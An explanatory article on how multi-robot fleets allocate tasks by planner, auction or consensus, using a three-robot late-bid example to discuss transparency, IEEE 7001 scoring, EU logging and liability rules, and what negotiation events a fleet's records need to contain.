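# Making the joint decisions of multi-robot systems transparent and auditable

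## How robots divide work, and what transparency means for the result

A multi-robot system, or fleet, consists of several robots whose tasks or movements depend on one another. Fleets deliver goods, explore, keep watch over an area, monitor the environment and help with search and rescue. In each case the robots have to answer what *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) calls the fundamental question: "which robot should execute which task?" Engineers call this problem task allocation.

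An allocation of work among robots is a joint decision. It depends on what several robots calculated, what messages they exchanged, which of those messages arrived in time, and the rule that produced the assignment. Each robot's log records only that robot's part. A fleet is auditable if an outsider can check, from evidence, what the robots decided, which of them made the decision, and which rule they used. How hard this is depends mainly on how the fleet divides its work.

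### Planner, auction or agreement

With a central planner, one program collects every robot's cost for every task and computes the whole assignment at once. If each robot does one task and each task needs one robot, this is the optimal assignment problem of operations research. Write c(i,j) for the cost of robot i doing task j, and let x(i,j) be 1 if robot i gets task j and 0 if it does not. The planner looks for the x that makes the sum of all c(i,j)·x(i,j) as small as possible, on condition that every robot gets one task and every task one robot. (Gerkey and Matarić maximise utility where this version minimises cost, which comes to the same thing.)

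Computing power seldom limits how robots divide work when each takes one task at a time. Gerkey and Matarić ran the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm from 1955, on a 700 MHz Pentium III. It solved problems with tens of robots and tasks in under a millisecond, and problems with 300 of each in under a second. When each robot queues up several tasks, the number of possible schedules grows exponentially, so trying them all is infeasible even for fairly small problems.

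The main objection to a planner is that the whole team depends on it. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, point out that it concentrates communication, computation and decision authority at one node. *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the single point of failure as a reason to decentralise. The same concentration helps an auditor, because the inputs and the decision are in one place.

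Robots can divide work by auction, usually in a form that goes back to *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980). A node with a task to hand out broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the form a bid should take and a deadline. Eligible nodes reply with bids. The announcing node ranks the bids and awards the task to the bidder it finds most suitable. Smith called this node the manager, though it is now more commonly called the auctioneer, and any node could take the role. The manager could award the task before the deadline if a satisfactory bid came in. Smith wrote that late bids were "not catastrophic" and at worst led to a suboptimal choice of contractor.

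Current methods keep this structure but change what a bid measures. In *Auction-Based Task Allocation with Energy-Conscientious Trajectory Optimization for AMR Fleets* (2026), a bid is the estimated energy needed to drive empty to the pick-up point and then carry the load to its destination. Each round awards one task to the lowest bidder. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) places auctions between central and distributed planning because they keep working when connections are limited. However, awarding tasks one at a time does not guarantee the best overall result. For the closely related greedy method, which repeatedly takes the best remaining pair of robot and task, Gerkey and Matarić report that only half the optimal utility is guaranteed in the worst case, but say anecdotal evidence suggests the method does extremely well on typical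 problems.

Open-RMF, an open-source framework for running several fleets in one building, is a working example. According to the Open Source Robotics Foundation's documentation, *Tasks in RMF*, a program called the dispatcher sends a bid notice to the fleet adapters, the programs that connect each fleet to the framework. Each adapter that can take the task replies with a cost, and the dispatcher compares the replies and awards the task. Open-RMF runs on the robot software ROS, whose *BidNotice* message definition includes a field for how long bidding stays open. ROS's *BidProposal* defines a bid as containing the fleet's name, the robot expected to do the job, the total cost of assignments before and after the new task, and the estimated finishing time. The award rule can be set to lowest cost, fastest finish or another criterion, so two sites could receive identical bids and pick different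 winners. The *Next Generation Open-RMF Roadmap* now labels this task system "legacy" and includes a plan to reimplement it behind the same interfaces.

Robots can also allocate tasks without an auctioneer. In the consensus-based auction algorithm, as Lott and Honary implement it, each robot keeps a table of the best bid it knows of for every task and which robot made it. The robot picks the best task on which its own bid beats the one in the table, records itself as the new owner, and sends the changed entry to the others. An incoming entry replaces a stored one if its bid is better or if it wins a fixed tie-break. A robot that finds itself outbid drops the task and can bid again later. The consensus-based bundle algorithm extends this method to ordered lists of tasks.

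This works as long as the tables converge. When robots hold different information, two of them may each believe they own the same task. Lott and Honary tested six decentralised methods in simulation under 25 communication conditions, 24 of them impaired. In the trials where the robots had to settle the whole allocation before moving, two methods produced viable and stable allocations in every condition, while three others lost stability or viability as communication got worse.

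In some methods, the robots don't even exchange bids. In *Communication-Free Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Partial Observations Using Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2026), each robot estimates where the others are, calculates the bids they would make, and runs the whole auction on its own, using a rule they all share. If their estimates agree, they reach the same result. An investigator would find no bid messages and would instead need each robot's estimates of the others' positions.

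However tasks are assigned, the robots must avoid one another on the way. Planners usually represent the floor as a graph of places and connections. In *Decision-Making under Uncertainty for Multi-Robot Systems*, Lacerda, Gautier and colleagues define a conflict as two robots occupying one node or trying to swap nodes. They also note that many allocation methods, including auctions, run separately from route planning, so the allocation cannot account for interference between robots that appears only once routes are planned. Open-RMF handles route conflicts through negotiation, separately from task assignment. According to OSRF's *RMF Core Overview*, the traffic schedule database detects an upcoming conflict and notifies the fleet managers (the software that controls each fleet), which submit their preferred itineraries and then alternatives that accommodate the others. A separate judging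 program, which the system integrator installs, chooses among the proposals. A late delivery may therefore result from the auction, the route negotiation, or both.

### Three robots, three tasks and a late bid

A small example makes the difficulty concrete. Three robots have three tasks to do, one each. The costs, in minutes, are these:

| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| R2 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
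| R3 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

An auctioneer offers the tasks in the order T1, T2, T3. Each task goes to the lowest bid that arrives before bidding closes, and a robot that has won a task stops bidding. When every message arrives on time, R1 wins T1 with a bid of 4 minutes, R2 wins T2 with 6 and R3 wins T3 with 10, for a total of 20 minutes. None of the other five possible assignments has a lower total.

But R1's bid of 4 for T1 arrives 0.3 seconds after bidding closes. The auctioneer compares the two bids it has, 5 from R2 and 8 from R3, and awards T1 to R2. R1 is still free when T2 comes up, and wins it with a bid of 7 against R3's 9. R3 takes T3 for 10. The total is 22 minutes.

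Assume that the auctioneer's software discards late messages without recording them. R1's log contains a bid of 4 and no award, so an engineer reading it alone might well conclude that another robot had bid less than 4. R2's log contains a bid of 5 and an award, and R3's contains two losing bids followed by a winning one. The auctioneer's log contains two bids for T1 and a correct award to the lower. Each log is consistent with a fleet that is working correctly, and no single robot's log shows why R1 ended up on T2.

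Even if the auctioneer notes the late arrival, the messages will not include R2's cost of 6 for T2, because R2 had already won T1 and so never bid for T2. Without that cost, nobody can show from the messages that 20 minutes was possible.

Whether the late bid made the outcome worse depends on the operator's objective. Lott and Honary distinguish MinSum, the team's total travel, from MinMax, the longest route any one robot covers. If we apply these objectives to minutes of work, the late bid raised the sum by a tenth, from 20 to 22, but left the maximum unchanged, because R3's 10 minutes is the longest job in both cases. If the robots start together, the last task finishes at the same time either way. The order of the auction also matters. If the auctioneer had started with T3, R1 would have won it at 9 minutes, R2 would have won T1 at 5 and R3 would have been left with T2 at 9, for a total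 of 23 minutes even with every bid on time. A total above 20 therefore does not by itself show that the network was at fault.

A fleet without an auctioneer would fail differently with the same bids. Suppose that R1's claim to T1 never reaches R2, either directly or through R3. R2 then keeps T1 with its bid of 5, and R1 keeps it with its bid of 4. R3 has received both claims and settles on T2. Two robots set off for T1 and none for T3. An investigator would have to work from three conflicting tables, because there is no award to look up.

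Users of real systems have encountered something like the late bid. In *Idle robot doesn't submit bid*, a discussion among Open-RMF users with log lines from April 2021, Achllle asked why an idle robot sometimes got no work. Once, the task went to another robot in the same fleet that still had one to finish. A reply listed several possible causes: the fleet's adapter might not accept that type of task, the request might name a waypoint missing from the robot's map, or the bidding window might close before the adapter had finished its calculation. In the last case, the adapter's log would still show a submitted bid, as R1's log does.

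The length of the bidding window is a compromise. In October 2024 dillonloh reported, in *Why a strict bidding time window system vs a timeout system*, that a ten-second window works while queues are short but fails as they grow, because the robots need longer to calculate their costs. If every bid arrives late, the task goes unassigned. A ten-minute window would fix this, but the dispatcher would then wait ten minutes even when all the bids arrive within seconds. The reply explained that the dispatcher cannot stop once every fleet has answered, because it has no count of the fleets. A missing bid in its record may therefore mean a late bid, a refusal, or no bidder. These forum exchanges do not show how often bids arrive late, but they do show that practitioners recognise the failure described in the example.

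### What the words mean

*Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (2017) uses the older definition of transparency, a mechanism that exposes the decision making of a single robot. In R1, such a mechanism would show how the robot calculated its cost of 4 minutes, and that calculation was fine.

*Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems* (Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, 2026) defines transparency relative to an observer. Y is transparent to an observer B to the degree that B can observe the relevant information X about Y. If Y is the award of T1 to R2, X includes the three bids, their arrival times, the closing time and the award rule. R1's maintenance engineer can observe only one bid and the absence of an award, so the award is nearly opaque to that engineer. Someone who can read both R1's log and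 the auctioneer's can observe much more of X.

Woodgate and colleagues sort the considerations under four dimensions, and each of them picks out something in the example.

- The epistemic dimension is the observer's standpoint. An observer may look at the system as a whole (22 minutes where 20 was possible) or at one interaction within it (the auction of T1), and may do so from inside or from outside. R1 is inside, and all it can register is that no award came.
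- The functional dimension covers the intrinsic properties of the system and the mechanisms by which it decides, here the cost estimates and the rule of the lowest bid before the close.
- Under the temporal dimension come past, present and future, and the question of whether an observer's understanding needs updating as the system changes. When the auctioneer awards T1, the effect on T2 has not happened yet.
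- The social dimension asks whether the observers and the observed are individuals or groups, and whether they meet once or repeatedly. One late bid looks like an accident. If R1's bids come late every afternoon, only a person who can compare many auctions will notice.

For robots that negotiate, transparency has to cover the exchange between them and the rule that governed it, as well as each robot's reasoning. Perfect insight into R1, R2 and R3 would turn up three sound cost estimates and no fault, because the problem came from the auction's closing time and a delayed message. A full transcript of the auction would also be insufficient on its own. It would not show whether R1's estimate of 4 minutes was good, because a bid such as the one ROS defines gives the resulting cost but not the map, battery level or other inputs used to calculate it.

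Three further terms need keeping apart from transparency.

Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through the messages and inputs that led to it. In the example, R1 did T2 because it was free when T2 came up, and it was free because R2 had won T1. R2 won because R1's bid of 4 arrived 0.3 seconds late and was left out of the comparison. Tracing this requires at least R1's record of sending the bid and the auctioneer's record of when the bid arrived and when the auction closed. It also requires clocks that agree, since 0.3 seconds means little otherwise; Smith assumed that all nodes were synchronised. Open access to the logs does not guarantee traceability. If all four logs were public but did not identify which auction each bid belonged to, the fleet would be fairly transparent but hard to trace.

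An explanation gives reasons for a decision in a form that its receiver can use. Woodgate and colleagues describe it as a communication intended to make something understandable, and they count it as useful if it is truthful and helps the receiver predict or infer more. "R2 made the lowest valid bid" is true but would not help an operator do either. With "R1's lower bid arrived 0.3 seconds after the close, so the auctioneer compared only R2 and R3", the operator knows to look into the late bid. They distinguish explanation from interpretability, which is the extent to which an observer can make sense of what they see. For example, an experienced engineer might understand the joined logs without an explanation.

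Auditability is the ability of someone outside the system to check from evidence what the fleet decided, which part of it decided, and under which rule. Woodgate and colleagues treat auditing, which they describe as tracing, inspecting and verifying decisions, as a key function of transparency. Auditability is stricter than traceability or explanation because an outsider must be able to check the evidence. The vendor's engineers may be able to trace the late bid with private tools and explain it well, but the customer still has to trust them. An auditor would want the announced closing time, the arrival time of each bid, the award rule then in force, and some grounds for believing that nobody had altered these since. The auditor would probably find that the auctioneer followed its rule exactly. The audit should separately consider whether it is sensible to reject a bid for being 0.3 seconds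 late, because merging the two questions will either excuse a poor rule or blame a program that applied it correctly.

### When more information does not help

A fleet should not necessarily record everything and show it to everybody, mainly because available information is not automatically meaningful or usable, as Woodgate and colleagues themselves point out. Among thousands of auctions a day, the one entry that matters would be hard to find. Woodgate and colleagues add that a system that discloses more but remains hard to interpret may lose the trust of the people around it. The effect of disclosure on trust also depends on how the agents behave. In one study they cite, openness about the agents' strategies raised people's trust when the agents played for themselves and lowered it when the agents cooperated unconditionally.

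Information can also change the behaviour it describes. Woodgate and colleagues cite work on traffic by Arnott and colleagues, in which every queuing driver learns of an additional road, many switch to it, and the delay grows for everyone. When only some drivers knew about the road, everyone could do better, though the informed drivers gained more. This matters mainly when participants have their own interests. Three competing contractors, unlike three robots under one owner, have a reason to exploit each other's costs. If R3's owner could read the bids of 4 and 5 before bidding closed, the owner could set R3's bid in response.

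The evidence is still worth keeping. If no component stores the arrival time of R1's bid, better presentation cannot recover it, and any explanation of the award is an untestable guess. But the objection is a reason not to measure transparency by the volume of data available. Woodgate and colleagues assess explanations by whether the receiver's inferences improve, and the same test is a better measure of transparency. One could give an operator the record of the example and ask which robot would have done which task if the window had stayed open a second longer. The right answer is R1 on T1, R2 on T2 and R3 on T3. An operator who has every log but cannot work this out does not understand how the tasks were allocated.

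The designer therefore has to decide separately what the fleet records and what each observer sees and when. The record can be complete even if some observers see only part of it. R3's owner might learn the winning bid only after bidding closes, the operator might get a single sentence about the late message, and an investigator might see the full record, including R2's unsent cost of 6 minutes for T2.

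## Who needs to know what, and what the law requires

A designer deciding what each observer sees can start from IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. Assessors who follow it score a system separately for each kind of observer, because a system that its engineers understand easily may baffle a bystander. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who helped write the standard, set out the idea in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017). He started from what he called a radical proposition, that people should always be able to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. He listed five groups with different reasons to ask: users, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and wider society.

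### How IEEE 7001 scores a system

The draft standard described in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) defines transparency as a transfer of information from the system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the decision, and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder, so a log that its reader cannot interpret doesn't count as transparent. Woodgate and colleagues could call the same log transparent because they separate transparency from interpretability.

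The draft keeps Winfield's five groups, with "wider society" now covering the general public and bystanders. Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that is achievable), and each level is a property that the assessor finds present or absent. Level 1 is what a well-designed system of 2021 would normally have. Some of the higher levels depended on methods that were still under research. In shortened form, and for robots only, Winfield and colleagues print the scales for two of the groups:

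| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
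| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if ...?" | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools from the designers for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. The users' levels are not cumulative, so a designer may offer the simulation instead of the manual. Level 3 for investigators was harder to reach than it looks, because no general standard for robot logs existed when the group wrote the draft. Road vehicles had a standard for event recorders, and another was in preparation.

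Engineers can use the scales to assess a finished system or to specify a new one. To illustrate specification, Winfield and colleagues invent a company that wants to sell a cleaning robot to hospitals. The company chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and the public. It chooses level 3 for investigators and for certifiers, who get a simulation model as well as the usual documents. For lawyers it chooses level 4, which requires a certified quality system, an ethical risk assessment, an ethical governance process, and complete audit trails for all of these. The company also has to justify what it leaves out. It justifies omitting levels 4 and 5 for investigators on the ground that the robot has only a few behaviours and does not learn.

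The result is a list of scores, with evidence for each and no overall total. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so Winfield and colleagues call it misleading to say only that a system "is compliant". A buyer who sees that claim should ask for the list. The standard doesn't set which levels are enough, because that depends on the harm a failure could do. For this, the draft refers designers to an ethical risk assessment such as the one in the British standard BS 8611. A contract should quote the published standard, since the draft's wording may differ.

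### A good score for every robot

If the owner of the three-robot fleet specifies level 4 for accident investigators and every maker delivers it, R1's log will include R1's reasons for bidding 4 minutes for T1 and for driving to T2. The log will still not show that the bid arrived late. A level 2 log does not have to include messages between robots. It must have time stamps, but the shortened definition does not require the robots' clocks to agree.

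The levels for users have the same weakness. If an operator asks R1 why it went to T2, "because I won the auction for T2" is a true answer and meets level 3. At level 4, the operator could ask what R1 would do if its bid for T1 arrived in time. R1 could not answer because it does not have the award rule or the bids of R2 and R3.

It would help to score the auctioneer too, and to report the lowest score instead of the average. If the auctioneer keeps no usable log, the four scores are 4, 4, 4 and 0, and their average of 3 hides the one gap that matters here. Even four scores of 4, however, would not ensure that anyone can join the logs.

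It makes more sense to score the fleet as one system. The draft's definition allows this, since it covers any system that can make decisions itself in response to input. The high-level decisions would then include the awards, and level 4 would require the reasons for them, namely which bids the auctioneer compared and which it left out. The argument for letting the hospital cleaner stop at level 3 would not apply to the fleet. R1, R2 and R3 have few behaviours, none of them learns, and the award rule fits in one sentence, but the investigator still lacks the reason for the award. Winfield and colleagues raised a similar problem when they asked, with neural networks in mind, whether something is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but not understand its emergent behaviour. They left the question open.

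Scoring the fleet as a whole leaves it unclear who is responsible. Level 5 puts a duty on "the robot's designers", but this fleet has three makers and perhaps an integrator who installed the auction. The draft treats designers, builders and operators as users of the standard, not as stakeholders who benefit from it. The maker of R1 therefore has no scale of its own, although it depends on the auctioneer's records to find out whether its product was at fault. Winfield and colleagues intended others to derive versions of the standard for particular fields, and a version for fleets could add the makers as a sixth stakeholder group.

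### What each party would ask about the late bid

Starting from questions avoids some of these difficulties, because a question does not depend on which machine holds the answer. The table applies this approach to the example, divides the five groups more finely, and adds the makers.

| Who asks | Question | Information that answers it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Why is R1 going to T2, and is it still worth changing? | R1's bid of 4, its late arrival, the positions and tasks of all three robots | Within seconds |
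| Worker who unloads the robots | How fast will loads reach me, and who decided that? | The objective of the allocation, any limit on the pace, expected arrival times | The objective before the system starts, arrival times minutes ahead |
| Bystander | Is this a robot, where is it about to go, and is it recording me? | Lights, sounds and markings on the robot, a public notice about stored data | Immediately, on the spot |
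| Safety certifier | Can a late or lost message ever put two robots in the same place? | The specification of the auction and the route negotiation, tests with delayed messages | Before service starts, and after each relevant change |
| Accident investigator | What did each robot and the auctioneer know, and when? | The joined record of bids, arrival and closing times, routes and sensor data | Preserved at once, read over days or weeks |
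| Insurer or court | Whose part failed, and was the award rule a reasonable one? | The investigator's findings, contracts, software versions, settings, test results | Months or years later |
| Maker of R1 | Did our robot send the bid late, or did something delay it on the way? | Sending, arrival and closing times on comparable clocks | Within days, before the next software release |

The last column affects the design most. The operator needs an explanation immediately, because reversing the award saves 2 minutes at best, and less with every metre that R1 and R2 drive towards the wrong tasks. The explanation has to appear on the screen without anyone asking for it, since the next morning's report would be too late. The court's answer has to remain available for years, through software updates and perhaps the bankruptcy of a supplier. The investigator's needs fall in between. The investigator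 can read the log later, but it has to be preserved from the start. If the auctioneer overwrites its log every night, an investigation that begins on the second day has nothing to work with.

To determine whether R1 was slow, its maker needs only three time values and assurance that they are comparable. It doesn't need to see that R2 bid 5 and R3 bid 8. Since R2 and R3 may come from competitors, it is easier to agree on answering this narrow question than on giving open access to the auction.

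The bystander's needs are closest to what the draft standard already covers. At level 1, the public should be able to recognise the robot as a machine. Winfield and colleagues also have the hospital robot show what it is doing through lights and sounds, and at level 2 they add information about the data it collects. A visitor doesn't need to know about the auction, but if the fleet reassigns R1 while it is moving, its lights have to change to show the new task, so even this signal depends on the joint decision.

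The certifier needs to know what happens for every possible message delay, whether the message arrives 0.3 seconds late, 3 seconds late or never. This includes the case without an auctioneer in which R1 and R2 both set off for T1. A record of that afternoon would be poor evidence because it covers only one late message.

### The objective, seen by the person who unloads

The objective, whether total minutes or the time of the last delivery, matters to the worker at the end of the route as well as to the owner. Suppose all three robots set off together and bring their loads to one packer, each arriving after the number of minutes in the cost table. With every bid on time, the loads arrive at minutes 4, 6 and 10. With the late bid, they arrive at minutes 5, 7 and 10, so the packer has five minutes between the first load and the last instead of six.

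A different allocation would suit the packer better. With R1 on T1, R3 on T2 and R2 on T3, loads arrive at minutes 4, 9 and 12, so the packer always has at least three minutes between loads. The allocation that uses the least robot time leaves only two minutes between the first load and the second. An auctioneer that awards each task to the lowest bid will not choose the packer's better option, because it uses 25 minutes of robot time instead of 20. The packer could read every bid without learning that the owner had counted robot minutes and ignored the gaps between loads.

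Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran found evidence that faster work contributed to a rise in non-severe injuries at Amazon's robotic fulfilment centres. Their study, published in *ILR Review* in April 2025, compared these centres with Amazon's conventional ones. It drew partly on records of more than 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots*. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. Non-severe injuries include strains and repetitive-motion problems, and can still put someone on restricted duties.

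The study compared kinds of warehouse and does not prove that any robot caused any injury. It did not test different rules for assigning tasks, so it can't show that a fleet should leave longer gaps between loads. Its data end in 2019, and many of Amazon's mobile robots work in restricted areas away from staff. Online comments that informed the researchers' interpretation mention picking targets two or three times those at conventional sites, but nobody has independently verified them. Amazon disputes that more robots make work less safe. It told reporters that its worldwide recordable incident rate improved by 43% from 2019 to 2025, but IBTimes UK points out that this figure does not separate robotic sites from the others.

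The two injury figures show opposite effects, which is consistent with robots taking over the heavy lifts while the remaining work gets faster. If that explanation is right, a workforce representative should ask what pace the allocation produces and who can change it. The answers are in the auctioneer's settings and the arrival times at the packing station, and a log from R1 contains neither.

### Which EU duties could reach a fleet

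The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) and Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230) both contain logging duties relevant to multi-robot systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and changed how the two laws interact. The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

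| Duty | Record | Minimum retention | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, tracing log | Data on interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, decision data | Safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, in machinery with self-evolving behaviour | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |
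| AI Act, listed uses such as managing workers | Automatic event logs | Six months | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, AI in certain regulated products | Automatic event logs | Six months | 2 August 2028 |
| Future rules for high-risk AI in machinery | Requirements that reflect the AI Act's, including those on logs | Not yet set | By 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's logging duties do not apply yet, and papers that describe them as in force are wrong. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its sections on high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus, the European Union's amending regulation, postponed that date a few days beforehand. A high-risk system already on the market before the new dates will have to comply only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The preamble to the Omnibus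 extends the exemption to further units of the same type and model. It does not mention fleets, so it is unclear whether adding a new make of robot to an existing auction counts as a significant change of design.

#### When allocation counts as high-risk

A system can become high-risk because of how it is used. The relevant entry on the Act's list, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems intended to "allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" in the management of workers. An auction among R1, R2 and R3 does not do this, because no person receives a task. If the same software sent the next load to whichever packer had worked fastest that morning, it would probably fall under the entry. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, the Commission's draft means that routine tools with little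 impact can stay outside the rules, but the rules apply once the output materially affects workers' rights or prospects.

The other route is through product safety, where an AI system may count as a "safety component". The Omnibus narrowed this term to exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The auctioneer in the example seems exempt, since its failure caused a 2-minute delay and endangered nobody. A program that keeps two robots from entering the same aisle is much more likely to qualify. Task allocation and route negotiation may therefore have different legal status in the same fleet, even though together they could cause a collision.

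It is also uncertain whether an auctioneer is an AI system. Under the Act's definition, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs. Picking the lowest of three numbers does not seem to meet this requirement, but a learned model that estimates R1's cost might. The definition may also cover systems that are not trained models. The European Union's list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems includes systems "based on search and optimisation", which could describe a central planner.

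#### What the AI Act's logs must contain

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a system that qualifies as high-risk to allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations of risk and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the user monitor the system. The article lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems, so a provider of high-risk allocation software would have to decide whether the arrival time of a rejected bid is relevant to these purposes. The argument that it is relevant is good if a late message can lead to a hazard, and weaker if it only causes delay.

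The text of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Each duty covers only the logs that party controls. In a mixed fleet, R1's maker may store its log in one place and the auctioneer's supplier in another, while the warehouse has access to neither. The warehouse could then satisfy Article 26 without holding any of the evidence.

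Under the same article, before an employer puts a high-risk system into service at the workplace, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to it. The packer therefore learns that the system exists, but the paragraph does not mention the system's objective, which is what the packer needs to know.

The Act could also help an integrator who needs data from several makers. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply. But the European Union's amended text exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models. An integrator whose fleet runs its auctions on Open-RMF could not rely on this provision to get help from the framework's developers, but could add the missing log entry because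 the code is open source.

#### Machinery after the Omnibus

The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists products to which the Act's detailed requirements do not apply directly. If an AI system is high-risk only because it is machinery, or a safety component in machinery, its maker and user do not have to follow Articles 12, 19 and 26. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the duty to log and the provider's duty to keep logs. Article 26 is not among the provisions listed for this transfer, so the new requirements need not include employers' duties to retain logs and inform workers.

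Until then, robot makers have to work with the Machinery Regulation's own rules. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, harmonised standards on AI are not yet available under the regulation, but its essential health and safety requirements still apply in full.

Those requirements mostly concern individual machines. The tracing log covers interventions and new versions of safety software. An engineer who shortens the bidding window on a separate server has probably not changed safety software, so the log need not include the change that made R1's bid late. Another rule requires machinery to collect evidence of changes to its installed software or configuration. This rule might cover an auctioneer running on R2's computer but not the same program running in a data centre. The one-year rule on decision data applies only to safety systems in machinery with self-evolving behaviour,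 and the award of T1 was not a safety decision.

The European Union's text is more useful to operators and certifiers. Autonomous mobile machinery must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and safe positioning, and alerts the supervisor when they need to step in. A supervisor would see R1 driving to T2 without a fault. Machinery with self-evolving behaviour must also, where relevant, communicate what it is going to do and why, but the explanation could still be the truthful but unhelpful one that R1 won the auction for T2. For certifiers, the text requires that an interrupted network connection not create hazards, and that the safety-related parts of control systems work coherently across a whole assembly of machines. If a fleet from several makers counts as such an assembly, someone has to check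 that the combination is safe.

The Machinery Regulation also contains an ergonomic design principle that directly concerns the packer. Designers should reduce stress and fatigue by, among other things, "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". The principle creates no duty to record the pace, so the owner would have to keep the arrival times at the packing station voluntarily to show whether a fleet complies with it.

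The Machinery Regulation requires both of its records "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. That rule gives an injured worker, an insurer or the maker of another robot no right to see them.

#### Evidence in a claim for damages

Injured people have a better chance under the new EU Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853). Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products, including software, that reach the market after that date. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and takes trade secrets into account. If the defendant doesn't comply with the order, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the defendant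 can rebut this. The Omnibus does not amend the directive. Procedure will depend on national law, so a maker selling in several countries should check the law in more than one.

The late bid alone would not support a claim, because the directive compensates natural persons for harm such as injury, not a warehouse for lost time. But suppose the late bid sent R1 to T2 and R1 injured someone on the way. The injured person generally has three years to bring proceedings after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A company may delete AI Act logs after six months and machinery decision data after a year. If it deletes them as soon as it is allowed to, it can comply with both regulations and have no records left to defend itself with.

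None of these duties clearly requires anyone to record when R1's bid arrived or that the auctioneer discarded it. A fleet owner who wants to answer the questions in the table needs purchase contracts that require these records, name the party that keeps them, and set a retention period long enough to cover the question asked last, which is usually the court's.

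## What to record when robots negotiate

To require suppliers to record a negotiation, a contract must list the entries they have to keep. Arrival times alone would reveal the late bid but little else. The record needs an entry for every step at which a robot, program or person could have changed who does what, including losing and unsent bids.

### Seven events

Every entry needs an identifier, the name of the robot or program that wrote it, that writer's own sequence number for the entry, and the writer's clock reading. It also needs the versions of the software, map and settings in use, and the identifiers of the earlier messages that the writer acted on. For example, R1's bid for T1 would refer to the announcement of T1, and the award would refer to the bids that the auctioneer compared. The table lists the additional fields for each kind of event.

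| Event | Further contents of the entry | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Task, who requested it, which robots the auctioneer invited, closing time, award rule and tie-break | T1, open to R1, R2 and R3, lowest bid before the close |
| Bid | Cost, and the position, battery level, queued tasks and route behind it | R1 bids 4 minutes |
| Rejection | The bid or proposal rejected, who rejected it, and the reason | R1's bid, 0.3 seconds late |
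| Award | Winner, bids compared, bids left out | R2 wins with 5 against R3's 8 |
| Acceptance | Whether the winner took the task, and what it was doing at the time | R2 confirms T1 |
| Reassignment | Old and new robot, the cause, and whether a new auction took place | None |
| Human override | Who intervened, what information they had, the command, and the decision it replaced | None |

The bid needs the most detail. R1's bid of 4 minutes depends on its position, route, battery level and map. If someone closed an aisle that morning and R1 still had the old map, it would have calculated the 4 minutes correctly from wrong data. R1 should store its position and battery level in the entry because they keep changing. It can refer to the map and software by version, as long as the owner keeps a copy of each version. An engineer could then replay the calculation by running it again from the recorded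 inputs.

Acceptance is a separate event because an award can get lost as easily as a bid. If R2 never received the award of T1, the auctioneer's log would show T1 as assigned even though no robot was driving to it.

Tasks can also be reassigned outside the auction. According to ROSCon's *The State of Open RMF*, when an operator takes an Open-RMF robot out of service, its queued tasks can move to compatible robots in the same fleet. When the robot returns, it may immediately receive tasks that were queued for others. The dispatcher's award names the winning fleet, as OSRF documents, so the award can still be accurate after a different robot takes over the task. The fleet's own software therefore has to record the change.

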